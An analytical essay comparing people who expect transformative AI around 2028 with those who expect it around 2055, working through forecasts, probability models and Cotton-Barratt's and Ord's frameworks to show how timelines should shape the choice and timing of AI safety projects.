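# Choosing AI safety projects and giving advice when people expect transformative AI in 2028 or in 2055

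## What people mean when they say 2028 or 2055

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of a civilisation. Some people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, expect it before 2030, while others expect it around the middle of the century. The date matters in practice because much safety work, such as completing a doctorate or founding a research field, takes years to have any effect.

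The disagreement is most awkward when one person advises another. Suppose an adviser expects transformative AI in 2028, and a student who expects it around 2055 is planning a five-year doctorate in a foundational part of AI safety, with the useful results coming towards the end. She tells him to drop it and find something he can finish within the year. If she is right about the date, the world will have little use for the thesis by the time it comes out, but if he is right, she will have talked him out of work that had more than twenty years to become useful. Neither can prove the other wrong before he has to decide, and they may not mean the same event by "transformative AI".

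### The threshold and the single year

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gives three examples of what would count as transformative: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if it pursued aims that people did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold for planning, because people want most of their plans to produce results before it, and the upheaval is likely to disrupt plans that would produce results later. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026), he called it the deadline for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Ord admits that the threshold is vague. He compares forecasters to hikers who can see from the valley that a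 mountain rises into the clouds, but who later cannot agree, as the haze thickens around them, whether they are in a cloud yet.

In this field, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated milestone. People usually shorten it to one year, such as the median or the mode. The median is the date by which the person gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving. The mode is the single most likely year, and it tends to fall earlier than the median because the probabilities trail off slowly into later decades. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the mode in the title of *AI 2027*, their scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In November 2025 they added a note that their medians had been somewhat later. Daniel Kokotajlo's own distribution for AI that matches top experts, which Ord reproduces, peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival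 by then, and his median is 2030. So a person who says "2028" may mean that AI has an even chance of reaching the milestone by then, or only about a one in four chance.

### Which event the year refers to

Two medians may still refer to different milestones. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts several separately. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company with one would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. This is close to full automation of AI R&D, the point at which AI systems can do all the research and engineering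 that improves AI. The group's Top-Expert-Dominating AI is broader, since it must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Ege Erdil, who argued for multi-decade timelines in a 2025 essay for the research institute Epoch AI, forecasts when remote work will be fully automated. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) lists other events people mean when they talk about timelines, including the first effects on the physical world, the point of no return (after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice), a visible AI takeover, and the death of everyone.

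People disagree about how far apart these events are. Mowshowitz expects an automated researcher to lead quickly to AI that can do everything else, because the researcher would work on improving AI. Ord suspects a longer gap. He told Wiblin that a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre might resemble a brilliant new graduate, and might need anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level. On his view, someone could expect automated coders in 2028 and a transformed world in the 2040s without contradiction. For someone who fears loss of control, the relevant date is the point of no return, which could pass well before anyone sees an AI in charge.

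This difference matters in practice for the student. A thesis on AI safety might lose most of its value once AI systems can do the same research faster, even if the wider economy has changed little. A thesis meant to inform a regulator might keep its value for as long as governments can act on it.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Some informed people expect transformative AI near 2028, and others expect it near 2055. Two of the best-known group forecasts come from Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has one question on "weakly general AI" and another, with a higher bar, on the "first general AI system"; each has drawn roughly 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts and of superforecasters,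 people with unusually good records at predicting world events. It sets a high bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), requiring AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

| Forecaster | When stated | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody deliberately slows development | 2027 |
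| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord, Forethought | 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| Erdil | 2025 | Full automation of remote work | about 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | June 2026 | AGI, on condition that it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
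| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | June 2026 | AGI, on the same condition | 2050 |

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median probability of that happening was 80%. Someone who held both median answers would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and would not reach 50% until some years later. A median of 2055 is therefore a reasonable reading of what the experts told the institute.

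Forecasts at the early end have moved a great deal, in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland, also of the project, had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They shortened them much more in November, when they all thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 and gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, had given such a researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

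A 5 November report by METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, influenced them most. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was running at very roughly twice its historical pace. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. The estimates are uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the overall pace were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimates. The same article describes a consensus, even among people who fear an AI takeover, that the extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months. Mowshowitz thinks the update goes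 in the right direction but puts the chance of the automated researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Other evidence from the autumn of 2026 supports both later and earlier dates. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that the systems manage far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scores forecasts against 18 months of progress and finds nearly all of them too slow, with the superforecasters among the worst. That is some reason to think the superforecasters' 2047 is too late, although people who misjudge 18 months of progress on benchmarks can still be right about an event twenty years away.

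The later dates in the table would once have seemed rather early. Ord cites Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, who observed that before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, "short" timelines meant something like 10 to 20 years, while "long" ones meant there was no sign of AGI coming within 30 years, if it came this century at all. Many people who defend long timelines now talk about 10 or 20 years. On Metaculus, the average forecast of the time remaining until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. By the older usage, 2055, about 29 years away, would barely count as a long timeline, but colleagues may now treat a student who expects AGI then as a sceptic.

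### Why the dates are so far apart

Much of the gap between the two dates comes from disagreement about whether progress in AI software can accelerate itself. If AI systems can do AI research, they can design better AI systems, which then do the research faster, and this loop might run largely on computers that the companies already have. A forecaster who believes in this "software-only singularity" mainly has to estimate when the loop will start. Erdil doubts that it would get far. He argues that a researcher's job is messier than writing code, so automating it should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. He adds that research needs experiments, which use computing power and data, and that extra thinking cannot replace those indefinitely. He gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the decade from 2025, algorithmic progress will become ten times faster for a few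 months while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. He also concedes that his arguments are not very strong. METR's finding of a 1.7-fold speed-up at one company is relevant but doesn't settle the question, since the speed-up is far below tenfold and could be either the first stage of the loop or most of what it will yield.

Without the loop, Erdil relies on economic trends. He estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, kept growing at its past exponential rate, it would reach that sum in seven or eight years. He expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, which lengthens his estimate from under a decade to roughly two decades. He still puts the chance of full automation of remote work within ten years at around 30%.

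Forecasters also disagree about how hard the remaining tasks are. Erdil cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at multi-step tasks such as compiling a research report. If the advantage keeps shrinking as tasks become longer and more like ordinary work, automating all remote jobs will take an enormous amount of computing power. He estimates that the world could afford enough in about 20 years, when $10 trillion a year might buy around ten times the processing capacity of all human brains. Ord has a different doubt, about whether current models can develop very advanced AI by themselves. They may be able to if the work consists mainly of small tweaks,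 each of which measurably improves the system. But it may instead depend on rare creative ideas, and he told Wiblin that AI systems have yet to show they can produce those.

### The 2028 forecaster and the 2055 forecaster

The adviser and the student can stand for the two positions. The 2028 forecaster has a median for transformative AI at the end of 2028. She only needs to believe that an automated AI researcher will arrive during 2027 and that transformative AI will follow within a year or so. The 2055 forecaster has a median at the end of 2055, ten years after Erdil's date for remote work. He might share Erdil's doubts about the software loop and then add several years for AI systems to gain experience and spread through the economy. Both are forecasting the same event, so the 27-year gap between them is a real disagreement.

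Either median allows for both early and late arrival. The 2055 forecaster can think it quite possible that transformative AI will arrive before he finishes his doctorate. The 2028 forecaster gives an even chance that it will not have arrived by the end of 2028, when a student who began a doctorate at the start of 2027 would be entering his third year.

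## Working out whether a project will be finished in time

If the student starts his five-year doctorate at the beginning of 2027, he needs to estimate the chance that transformative AI arrives after the end of 2031. For any project, the method is to estimate its payoff time, the number of years from starting it until it has most of its effect, and then find the chance that AI takes longer than that to arrive. A median of 2028 or 2055 isn't enough to find this chance, because it is only one point on a person's probability distribution.

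### How much a single year leaves out

Kokotajlo is known for early dates and publishes his whole distribution. Ord's essay for Forethought reproduces the version for AI that matches top experts. It peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and its median is 2030. Its 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a smart policymaker hearing this and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea, because AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance of falling outside even that range. Ord thinks this summary undersells the forecast a little, but he still prefers it to "4 years", which nearly everyone would take to mean between three and five.

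He also divides the distribution by US presidential term. It implies a 28% chance that such AI arrives during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but someone who planned only for that term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong. Even on this forecast, from a leading believer in early arrival, a project that needed until the end of the next term, in January 2033, would have a 37% chance of finishing before such AI arrives.

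Single years also mislead people about how much a forecaster has changed his mind. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complain that the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers compared the old mode of 2027 with a later figure of a different kind, which they mistook for Kokotajlo's view but which came from a model set to Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030. It moved much further in earlier years, from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, according to the group's reconstruction.

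The distribution in Ord's essay dates from early 2026. By April, the AI Futures Project had made its medians for the same milestone about a year and a half earlier. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez later that year, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo put his median for full automation of AI R&D at the end of 2028. He is a real example of the 2028 forecaster, although his forecast is for a narrower event than transformative AI.

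A planner who uses the group's newer figures should first move them somewhat later, to allow for governments slowing development down. Since August, Lifland and colleagues have forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. To slow it down, the group has proposed a verified deal between the US and China, under which AI would reach the level of top experts only in the mid-2030s. According to the Rodriguez interview, the group gives something like that deal a 5–20% chance of happening.

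### The two forecasters compared

Suppose the adviser's and the student's forecasts are both lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. A lognormal distribution rises quickly to a peak and trails off slowly, which is roughly the shape Ord thinks everyone's forecast should have. Suppose also that, counting from the end of 2026, her median wait is 2 years and his is 29, and that both bell curves have a standard deviation of 1.2 in natural-log units. Each forecast then puts 80% of the probability between the median wait divided by 4.7 and the median multiplied by 4.7. Kokotajlo's forecast is about as broad, since Ord reads it as a 10% chance within one year, a median about four years away and a 10% chance of more than 25 years.

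The chance that AI arrives after *t* years is then

1 − Φ(ln(*t*/*m*) / 1.2),

where *m* is the median wait and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For a five-year project on her forecast, ln(5/2) is 0.92, and dividing by 1.2 gives 0.76. About 22% of a bell curve lies above 0.76, so she gives the project a 22% chance of finishing before AI arrives.

| Payoff time | Chance AI arrives later, 2028 forecaster | Chance AI arrives later, 2055 forecaster |
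|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 72% | 99.7% |
| 3 years | 37% | 97% |
| 5 years | 22% | 93% |
| 10 years | 9% | 81% |
| 20 years | 3% | 62% |

These figures are illustrative and the spread is an assumption, but they make both people look less extreme than their medians do. Although her median is only two years away, she gives a five-year project a better than one in five chance of finishing in time. He gives almost a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years, and his single most likely date is in late 2033.

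The forecasters disagree by a factor of about 4 on whether a five-year project will finish in time (he says 93%, she says 22%). They disagree far more, by a factor of more than 20, on whether AI will arrive within three years (she says 63%, he says 3%). Their dispute therefore matters most for work that is useful only if AI comes very soon, such as an emergency plan written around the companies and officials now in charge. She thinks such a plan will probably be needed, while he thinks it will almost certainly be wasted.

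She expects transformative AI in 2028 and he expects it in 2055, but both expect a one-year project to be finished in time. If its results stay useful for decades, he has little reason to object to it. When she urges him to find a project he can finish within the year, he should ask whether its results would still be worth having in 2040.

The factor by which the two forecasters differ on finishing in time rises to 9 for a ten-year project and to more than 20 for a twenty-year one, so they disagree about as much over very long projects as over arrival within three years. If both forecasters were less certain, with a spread of 1.6, the factor of 4 for the five-year project would fall to 3 and the factor of 20 for arrival within three years to about 8. If they were more certain, with a spread of 0.8, the two factors would be about 8 and 300. The factor for arrival within three years is larger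 in each case, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the spread.

For someone who expects AI early, the value of a long project depends on the chance that AI arrives late, which is the part of the forecast with the least evidence behind it. The AI Futures Project's model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, judged this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, as Lifland and colleagues report. His change raised the chance that the Automated Coder arrives after January 2035 from just over 10% to 20%. That nearly doubles the expected value of any project that needs until then and has to finish before the Automated Coder arrives.

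### A book that takes five years

After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord thought there was no time to write another. He now finds that argument weaker than he did then. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have real impact, including the time to plan it, win a contract, write it and get it published, and then a year or more for enough people to absorb it. On his timeline, which has a median of 2038, there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would have with no deadline.

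In his interview with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says he would regret starting a project if AI arrived before he finished it, but he distinguishes feeling foolish from having made the wrong decision in expectation. He argues that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value to the chance that AI arrives early and still easily beat an alternative with a tenth or a hundredth of the impact.

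Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after taking timelines into account, because he thinks the best option is quite often several times better than the second best. This estimate depends on a timeline like his.

Suppose the 2028 forecaster's best alternative to the book is a project that pays off in one year. She gives the project a 72% chance of finishing in time and the book a 22% chance, so the book is worth choosing only if it is more than 3.2 times as valuable as the project. The book would need to be only 1.07 times as valuable for the 2055 forecaster, and about 1.25 times for Ord.

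Now take a book that is worth twice as much as the short project. Ord should write it, because 80% of 2 is 1.6 and the short project is worth at most 1. She should not, because on her forecast the book is worth 0.45 and the short project 0.72. If the book were worth ten times as much she should write it after all, at 2.2 against 0.72. So Ord's argument fails for her when the long project is better, but less than about three times better. For a project that takes ten years, it fails until the advantage reaches eightfold. Half is therefore probably too generous an estimate for someone with her median. (All this counts a given success as equally valuable whenever AI arrives, although equally likely dates may deserve unequal effort.)

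The comparison still slightly undervalues the short project, because whoever takes it can start another after a year. Over five years she could attempt five such projects in a row. On her forecast, an average of about 2.1 of them would be finished before AI arrives, and on his about 4.8. For the book to be the better use of the five years, it has to be worth more than 9.4 one-year projects to her and more than 5.2 to him. With no deadline, it would have to be worth more than 5. Her early date therefore raises the value the book needs by a factor of slightly less than two, and much of the case against the book is that it takes a long time. This calculation assumes that good one-year projects keep turning up, which someone in a small field may doubt.

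### Where the estimate goes wrong

Checking only whether a project will finish before the median date ignores how likely it is to finish in time. The 2028 forecaster would refuse any project longer than two years, even though she gives a five-year project a 22% chance of finishing in time. The 2055 forecaster would accept a twenty-year project as safe, even though he gives it a 38% chance of finishing too late.

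Someone who shared Kokotajlo's median of 2027 in December 2022 might have turned down a five-year project because it would not be due until December 2027. When Rodriguez interviewed him in 2026, Kokotajlo's median even for full automation of AI R&D was the end of 2028, a year after the project would have been due. By that forecast, the project would have had a better than even chance of finishing before AI R&D was fully automated.

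A project may also produce some of its value even if it isn't finished in time. The student's useful results come towards the end of his doctorate, but perhaps he could reorder the work so that two-fifths of its value arrives after two years. This would raise the share of the value expected to arrive in time from 22% to 33% on her forecast, and from 93% to 95% on his. If he can reorder the work without losing much that he cares about, he can make the thesis half as valuable again on her forecast. Some projects can also be designed from the start to be useful at several dates.

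A late result may still be worth something, even if transformative AI disrupts the plan. If a late thesis kept a quarter of its value, then on her forecast the original version, with all its results at the end, would be worth 42% of its full value.

The last mistake has the opposite effect and makes long projects look safer than they are. People tend to count only the time until they finish the work, but the payoff time runs until other people have used it. Ord's five years for a book include at least a year after publication. A five-year doctorate might need two more years before other researchers build on it or a company adopts the method. With a payoff time of seven years instead of five, her chance of finishing in time, including that use by others, drops by about a third, from 22% to 15%, while his drops only from 93% to 88%. Short projects are also affected. On her forecast, the chance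 for a one-year project falls from 72% to 50% if it ends up taking two years.

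## Comparing an hour of work for early arrival with an hour for late arrival

An hour of safety work may do much more good if AI arrives while few people are working on the problem than if it arrives when thousands are. The hour may also be wasted if it is spent before anyone can see what the problem will look like. Leverage is how much a given effort improves the outcome if AI arrives on a particular date, regardless of how likely that date is. To compare an hour for early arrival with an hour for late arrival, a planner has to multiply the probability of each by its leverage.

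The 2055 forecaster gives transformative AI a 19% chance of arriving within ten years, but he should still spend his next hour on early arrival if an hour achieves five times as much when AI comes early. Counting the value of a late-arrival hour as 1 if AI comes late, he can expect 0.19 × 5 = 0.95 from an hour of work for early arrival and 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 from an hour for late arrival.

### Five reasons to work sooner or later

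In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord expected most of the risk from AI to lie about 25 to 35 years ahead, roughly as far off as transformative AI is for the 2055 forecaster today. He based this on a survey of 174 experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers.

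Ord describes five factors, of which only nearsightedness favours waiting. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then discovers that a different risk mattered more, that mainstream researchers were going to solve her problem anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she could have achieved more by waiting until she knew.

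Course-setting, or working out where a field should be heading, is more valuable when done early. Ord's example is a movement that builds up specialists in one risk when it should be building up people who can work on several. The sooner someone notices the mistake, the less effort is misdirected. Self-improvement is also more valuable early, as a degree is at the start of a career, because more years remain to use it. Ord counts only lasting gains that need little upkeep. For an organisation, an important gain of this kind is a lower risk of collapse.

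Growth means using labour now to have more of it later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruiting can do much better, and Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could very well produce a hundred hours of work later. Recruiting slows once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest, and growing too fast can change the movement's values or make it fall apart.

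The fifth factor is serial depth. Some work has to be done in order, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If safety depends on a long chain of discoveries, hiring more researchers near the end won't make up for a late start. The student could argue that his doctorate is serial work, since other people may need his foundational work before they can begin. Ord was less certain of this factor than of the others. He didn't know how many years ahead such research has to start, and the examples he had seen from business spanned a couple of years at most.

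Taking these factors together, Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. If he was measuring both against an hour of later research, an hour of recruiting in 2014 could have been worth a hundred hours of research in 2014. He advised people to concentrate on direction, skills and growth for the next decade and to do more research on specific risks in the decades after that. He allowed for some early research, for example to find out whether a risk is credible or to win over academics, but he valued it for its effect on direction and growth.

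Both of these figures depend on how far away transformative AI is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplied much of the field's early money and staff, at 10–25% a year. At those rates, one recruit becomes between 16 and 650 people after 29 years, but only 1.2 to 1.6 after two. (A movement would reach Ord's plateau long before it had grown 650-fold.) By the 2028 forecaster's median date, recruiting will therefore have hardly had time to produce more work than it took. Nearsightedness is also a much smaller problem for her, because she can already see which companies and kinds of system are involved. Ord's reasoning, applied to her forecast, favours doing the specific research now.

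Funding growth can also reverse within months, so a forecast of another decade of steady growth may be wrong. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* cites a rough estimate that effective altruist funding grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. Then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. According to *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), which compiles a dataset of the field's grants and organisations, FTX's charitable fund had given AI safety an estimated $32 million in about half a year, and some recipients had to return their grants.

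### Why an hour achieves less in a crowded field

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that the main reason to take early arrival seriously is that fewer people will be able to work on the problem. Ord's essay hardly discusses this. Many people will have the chance to work on a risk that arrives in forty years, but only people working now can do anything about one that arrives in five. If extra work brings diminishing returns, an hour does more good on the problem that will receive less work in total.

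To put a number on this, one needs to know how the chance of success rises with effort. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, from a group that published work by both Ord and Cotton-Barratt, starts from near-total ignorance. Suppose that people will solve a problem once they have put in a certain amount of work, and that nobody knows this amount even to the nearest factor of ten. It is then reasonable to think that every doubling of the total work is about equally likely to be the one that solves the problem. If the amount lies somewhere between *x* and *y*, the chance that a total of *z* is enough is

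ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*),

and one more unit of work raises that chance by

1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)).

Suppose a problem might need anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years of work, and each of the four factors of ten in that range is equally likely to contain the amount needed. A total of 100 researcher-years then gives a 25% chance of success, and 1,000 gives 50%. One more researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points when the total is 100, but only about 0.011 when it is 1,000. The value of an extra year is inversely proportional to the total, so it falls to a tenth if other people's work makes the total ten times as large.

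The total here is all the work people will have done by the time they need the solution, including work nobody has started yet. An hour in 2027 and an hour in 2035 add the same amount to it if AI arrives after both and both are equally relevant. The hour in 2027 may go to an easier part of the problem, but somebody else would have done that part later. A later post by Cotton-Barratt extends the argument from one problem to a whole research field.

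### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt counted AI as coming soon if it arrived within 20 years, and later if it arrived between 20 and 70 years out. He left out anything beyond 70 years. The value of an extra hour of early work, divided by the value of an extra hour of late work, is then

(*p*<sub>early</sub> / *p*<sub>late</sub>) × (*n*<sub>early</sub> / *n*<sub>late</sub>) × (*r*<sub>late</sub> / *r*<sub>early</sub>).

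Here *p* is the probability that AI arrives in that period. The relevance, *n*, accounts for nearsightedness by measuring how useful an hour today is compared with an hour close to AI's arrival. The total work the problem will receive is *r*. The late total is in the numerator because an hour is worth 1 divided by the total.

The inputs came from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight of them estimated the probability ratio after a discussion, with a median of 0.22. Relevance and resources each had five estimates, made without discussion, with medians of 1.5 and 10. The product of the three medians is 3.3. On these figures, an hour of work for early arrival did about three times as much direct good as an hour for late arrival, although late arrival was between four and five times as likely.

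He also dropped a term for how uncertain each problem's difficulty is, because it rarely matters much. Even if one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, including it would change the result by at most a factor of 2.

The model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt thought this particularly questionable, and his second model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work in proportion. If someone adds 1% to all the work ever done on a problem, the total stays 1% higher from then on. Under logarithmic returns a 1% increase is worth the same however large the total becomes, so it no longer matters how crowded the field will be. It matters only how much work people have already done, since an hour is a bigger percentage of a small stock than of a large one. The ratio becomes

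(*p*<sub>early</sub> / *p*<sub>late</sub>) × (*h*<sub>late</sub> / *h*<sub>early</sub>),

where *h* is the work done so far. The median of five estimates was that the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Late work therefore comes out about one and a half times as valuable as early work. The assumptions help it to win, because growth in this model never levels off before AI arrives.

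Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Individual estimates ranged from 0.17 to 1.7 for probability, 0.5 to 3 for relevance and 1.4 to 30 for resources. Multiplying the three lowest gives 0.12, and the three highest 153. Probably nobody held either set, but he noted that switching from one researcher's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. He was more confident that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity on one side is often better than a typical one on the other. He also concluded from the growth model that people who work for late arrival should choose work that will attract others.

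In *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the online post that announced the paper, Cotton-Barratt suggested preparing for early arrival by studying the designs most likely to produce AI, working on ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values in case AI could learn them easily. He said all of this might prove useless in hindsight and still be worth trying, and he suspected that people avoid such work because they hate to look silly. If someone rightly gives early arrival a 1% chance, the work will usually look like a waste of time twenty years later.

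### The same model with the two forecasters' dates

The student can put his own forecast into the first model. He gives AI a 38% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 39% chance of arriving in the 50 years after that, so his probability ratio with the 20-year and 70-year cut-offs is 0.97. This is more than four times the ratio for the median researcher at the institute in 2015.

But he and his adviser are arguing about periods much shorter than 20 years. The table uses cut-offs of ten and three years and counts every later date as late. The probabilities come from the lognormal forecasts used earlier for payoff times.

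| Forecast | Cut-off for early arrival | Probability ratio | Relevance ratio | Resource ratio | Value of early work divided by late work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 2015 estimates | 20 years | 0.22 | 1.5 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 2055 forecaster | 10 years | 0.23 | 1.5 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 2055 forecaster | 3 years | 0.03 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 2055 forecaster | 10 years | 0.23 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 2028 forecaster | 3 years | 1.7 | 1.5 | 10 | 26 |
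| 2028 forecaster | 10 years | 10 | 1.5 | 2 | 30 |

So a late median does not by itself make early-arrival work a mistake. With a ten-year cut-off and the 2015 figures for relevance and resources, the 2055 forecaster should value an hour of early work about 3.5 times as much as an hour of late work, even though he thinks late arrival is more than four times as likely. The two are equally valuable if the late problem will receive about 2.9 times as much work as the early one. If it will receive only twice as much, he should prefer late work. His decision therefore depends on how much work other people will do, which he could easily overlook while arguing about dates.

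The three-year cut-off gives a different answer, and it is closer to what his adviser is asking of him. If she wants him to drop the doctorate for something that matters only if AI arrives by the end of 2029, he should decline on his own forecast, because an hour of such work is worth less than half an hour of late work. The late problem would have to receive 22 times as much work before he should agree. But she could reasonably ask him to work on something for the early 2030s, and he would not have to accept her date to say yes. (Many projects would help on both sides of the cut-off, and the model treats the two kinds of work as separate.)

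In the growth model, with the old historical ratio of 3, the 2055 forecaster's ten-year figure is about 0.7. He could therefore believe that direct work should aim at early arrival and recruiting at late arrival. The 2028 forecaster gets about 30 from the same calculation, so he has no reason to divide the work this way.

### How much will other people do?

The resource ratio of 10 dates from when the field was tiny. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put total spending at $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at two organisations, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. *A genealogy of AI safety* itemises about $335 million in grants from 2024 to mid-2026, or about $134 million a year, roughly 40 times the 2015 figure. The comparison is loose because AI Impacts estimated organisations' budgets, while the newer dataset counts only grants its compiler could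 itemise.

The larger field makes an hour less valuable whether AI arrives early or late, which does not in itself change the ratio. But it also makes further growth harder. In 2015, so few people were working in the field that it was easy to imagine ten times as much work being done in total if AI took decades. The field has since grown about fortyfold and may have less room to grow. And if AI arrives early now, the field will already have done a substantial amount of work.

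A rough calculation suggests what the resource ratio might be today. Suppose the field's work to date equals five years of work at its present pace, and the pace never changes. Averaged over the 2055 forecaster's distribution, the late problem then receives about 3.7 times as much work as the early one, and an hour of early work is worth only 1.3 times as much as an hour of late work. If total work to date grew by 10% a year instead, the resource ratio would be about 7 and an hour of early work would be worth 2.5 times as much. If the pace stays constant but governments and companies rush to help just before AI arrives, whenever that is, and add as much work as the present field would do in 22 years, the resource ratio falls to 2 and an hour of early work is worth only 0.7 times as much as an hour of late work.

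That last case matters to the claim that early arrival is neglected. A rush at the end would help whether AI arrives early or late, but it would make a bigger proportional difference if AI arrives early, because people would have done less by then. There is some evidence that large new funders can appear quickly. In the same dataset, government funding overtakes philanthropy around 2023, with about $159 million from the UK's AI Security Institute alone. It is much less clear whether such money would arrive in time, or whether anyone could spend it well in the last year or two before AI arrives.

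Uncertainty about the late total also weakens the case for early work. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the model should use the average of 1/*r* for each problem, which is larger than 1 divided by the average of *r*. Suppose the late problem is equally likely to receive 2 or 18 times as much work as the early one. The average is 10, but the formula should use a ratio of only 3.6, because an hour is worth much more if few other people work on the problem. The student's advantage for early work at ten years then drops from 3.5 to about 1.2. Uncertainty about the early total has the opposite effect, though he probably knows more about the next ten years than about the forty after them.

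The three-year row of the table is only a first approximation, because moving the cut-off changes these inputs as well as the probabilities. If AI arrives within three years, people will have had less time to work on the problem, which raises the resource ratio. But late arrival then includes the years from 2030 to 2036, when the total would also be small. At a constant pace the two effects nearly cancel, so the ratio rises only from 3.7 to 3.9. Relevance probably rises too, since it is easier to know what will help against systems that companies are already building. But for early work to break even at three years, the relevance ratio would have to exceed 8, and the highest of the 2015 estimates was 3.

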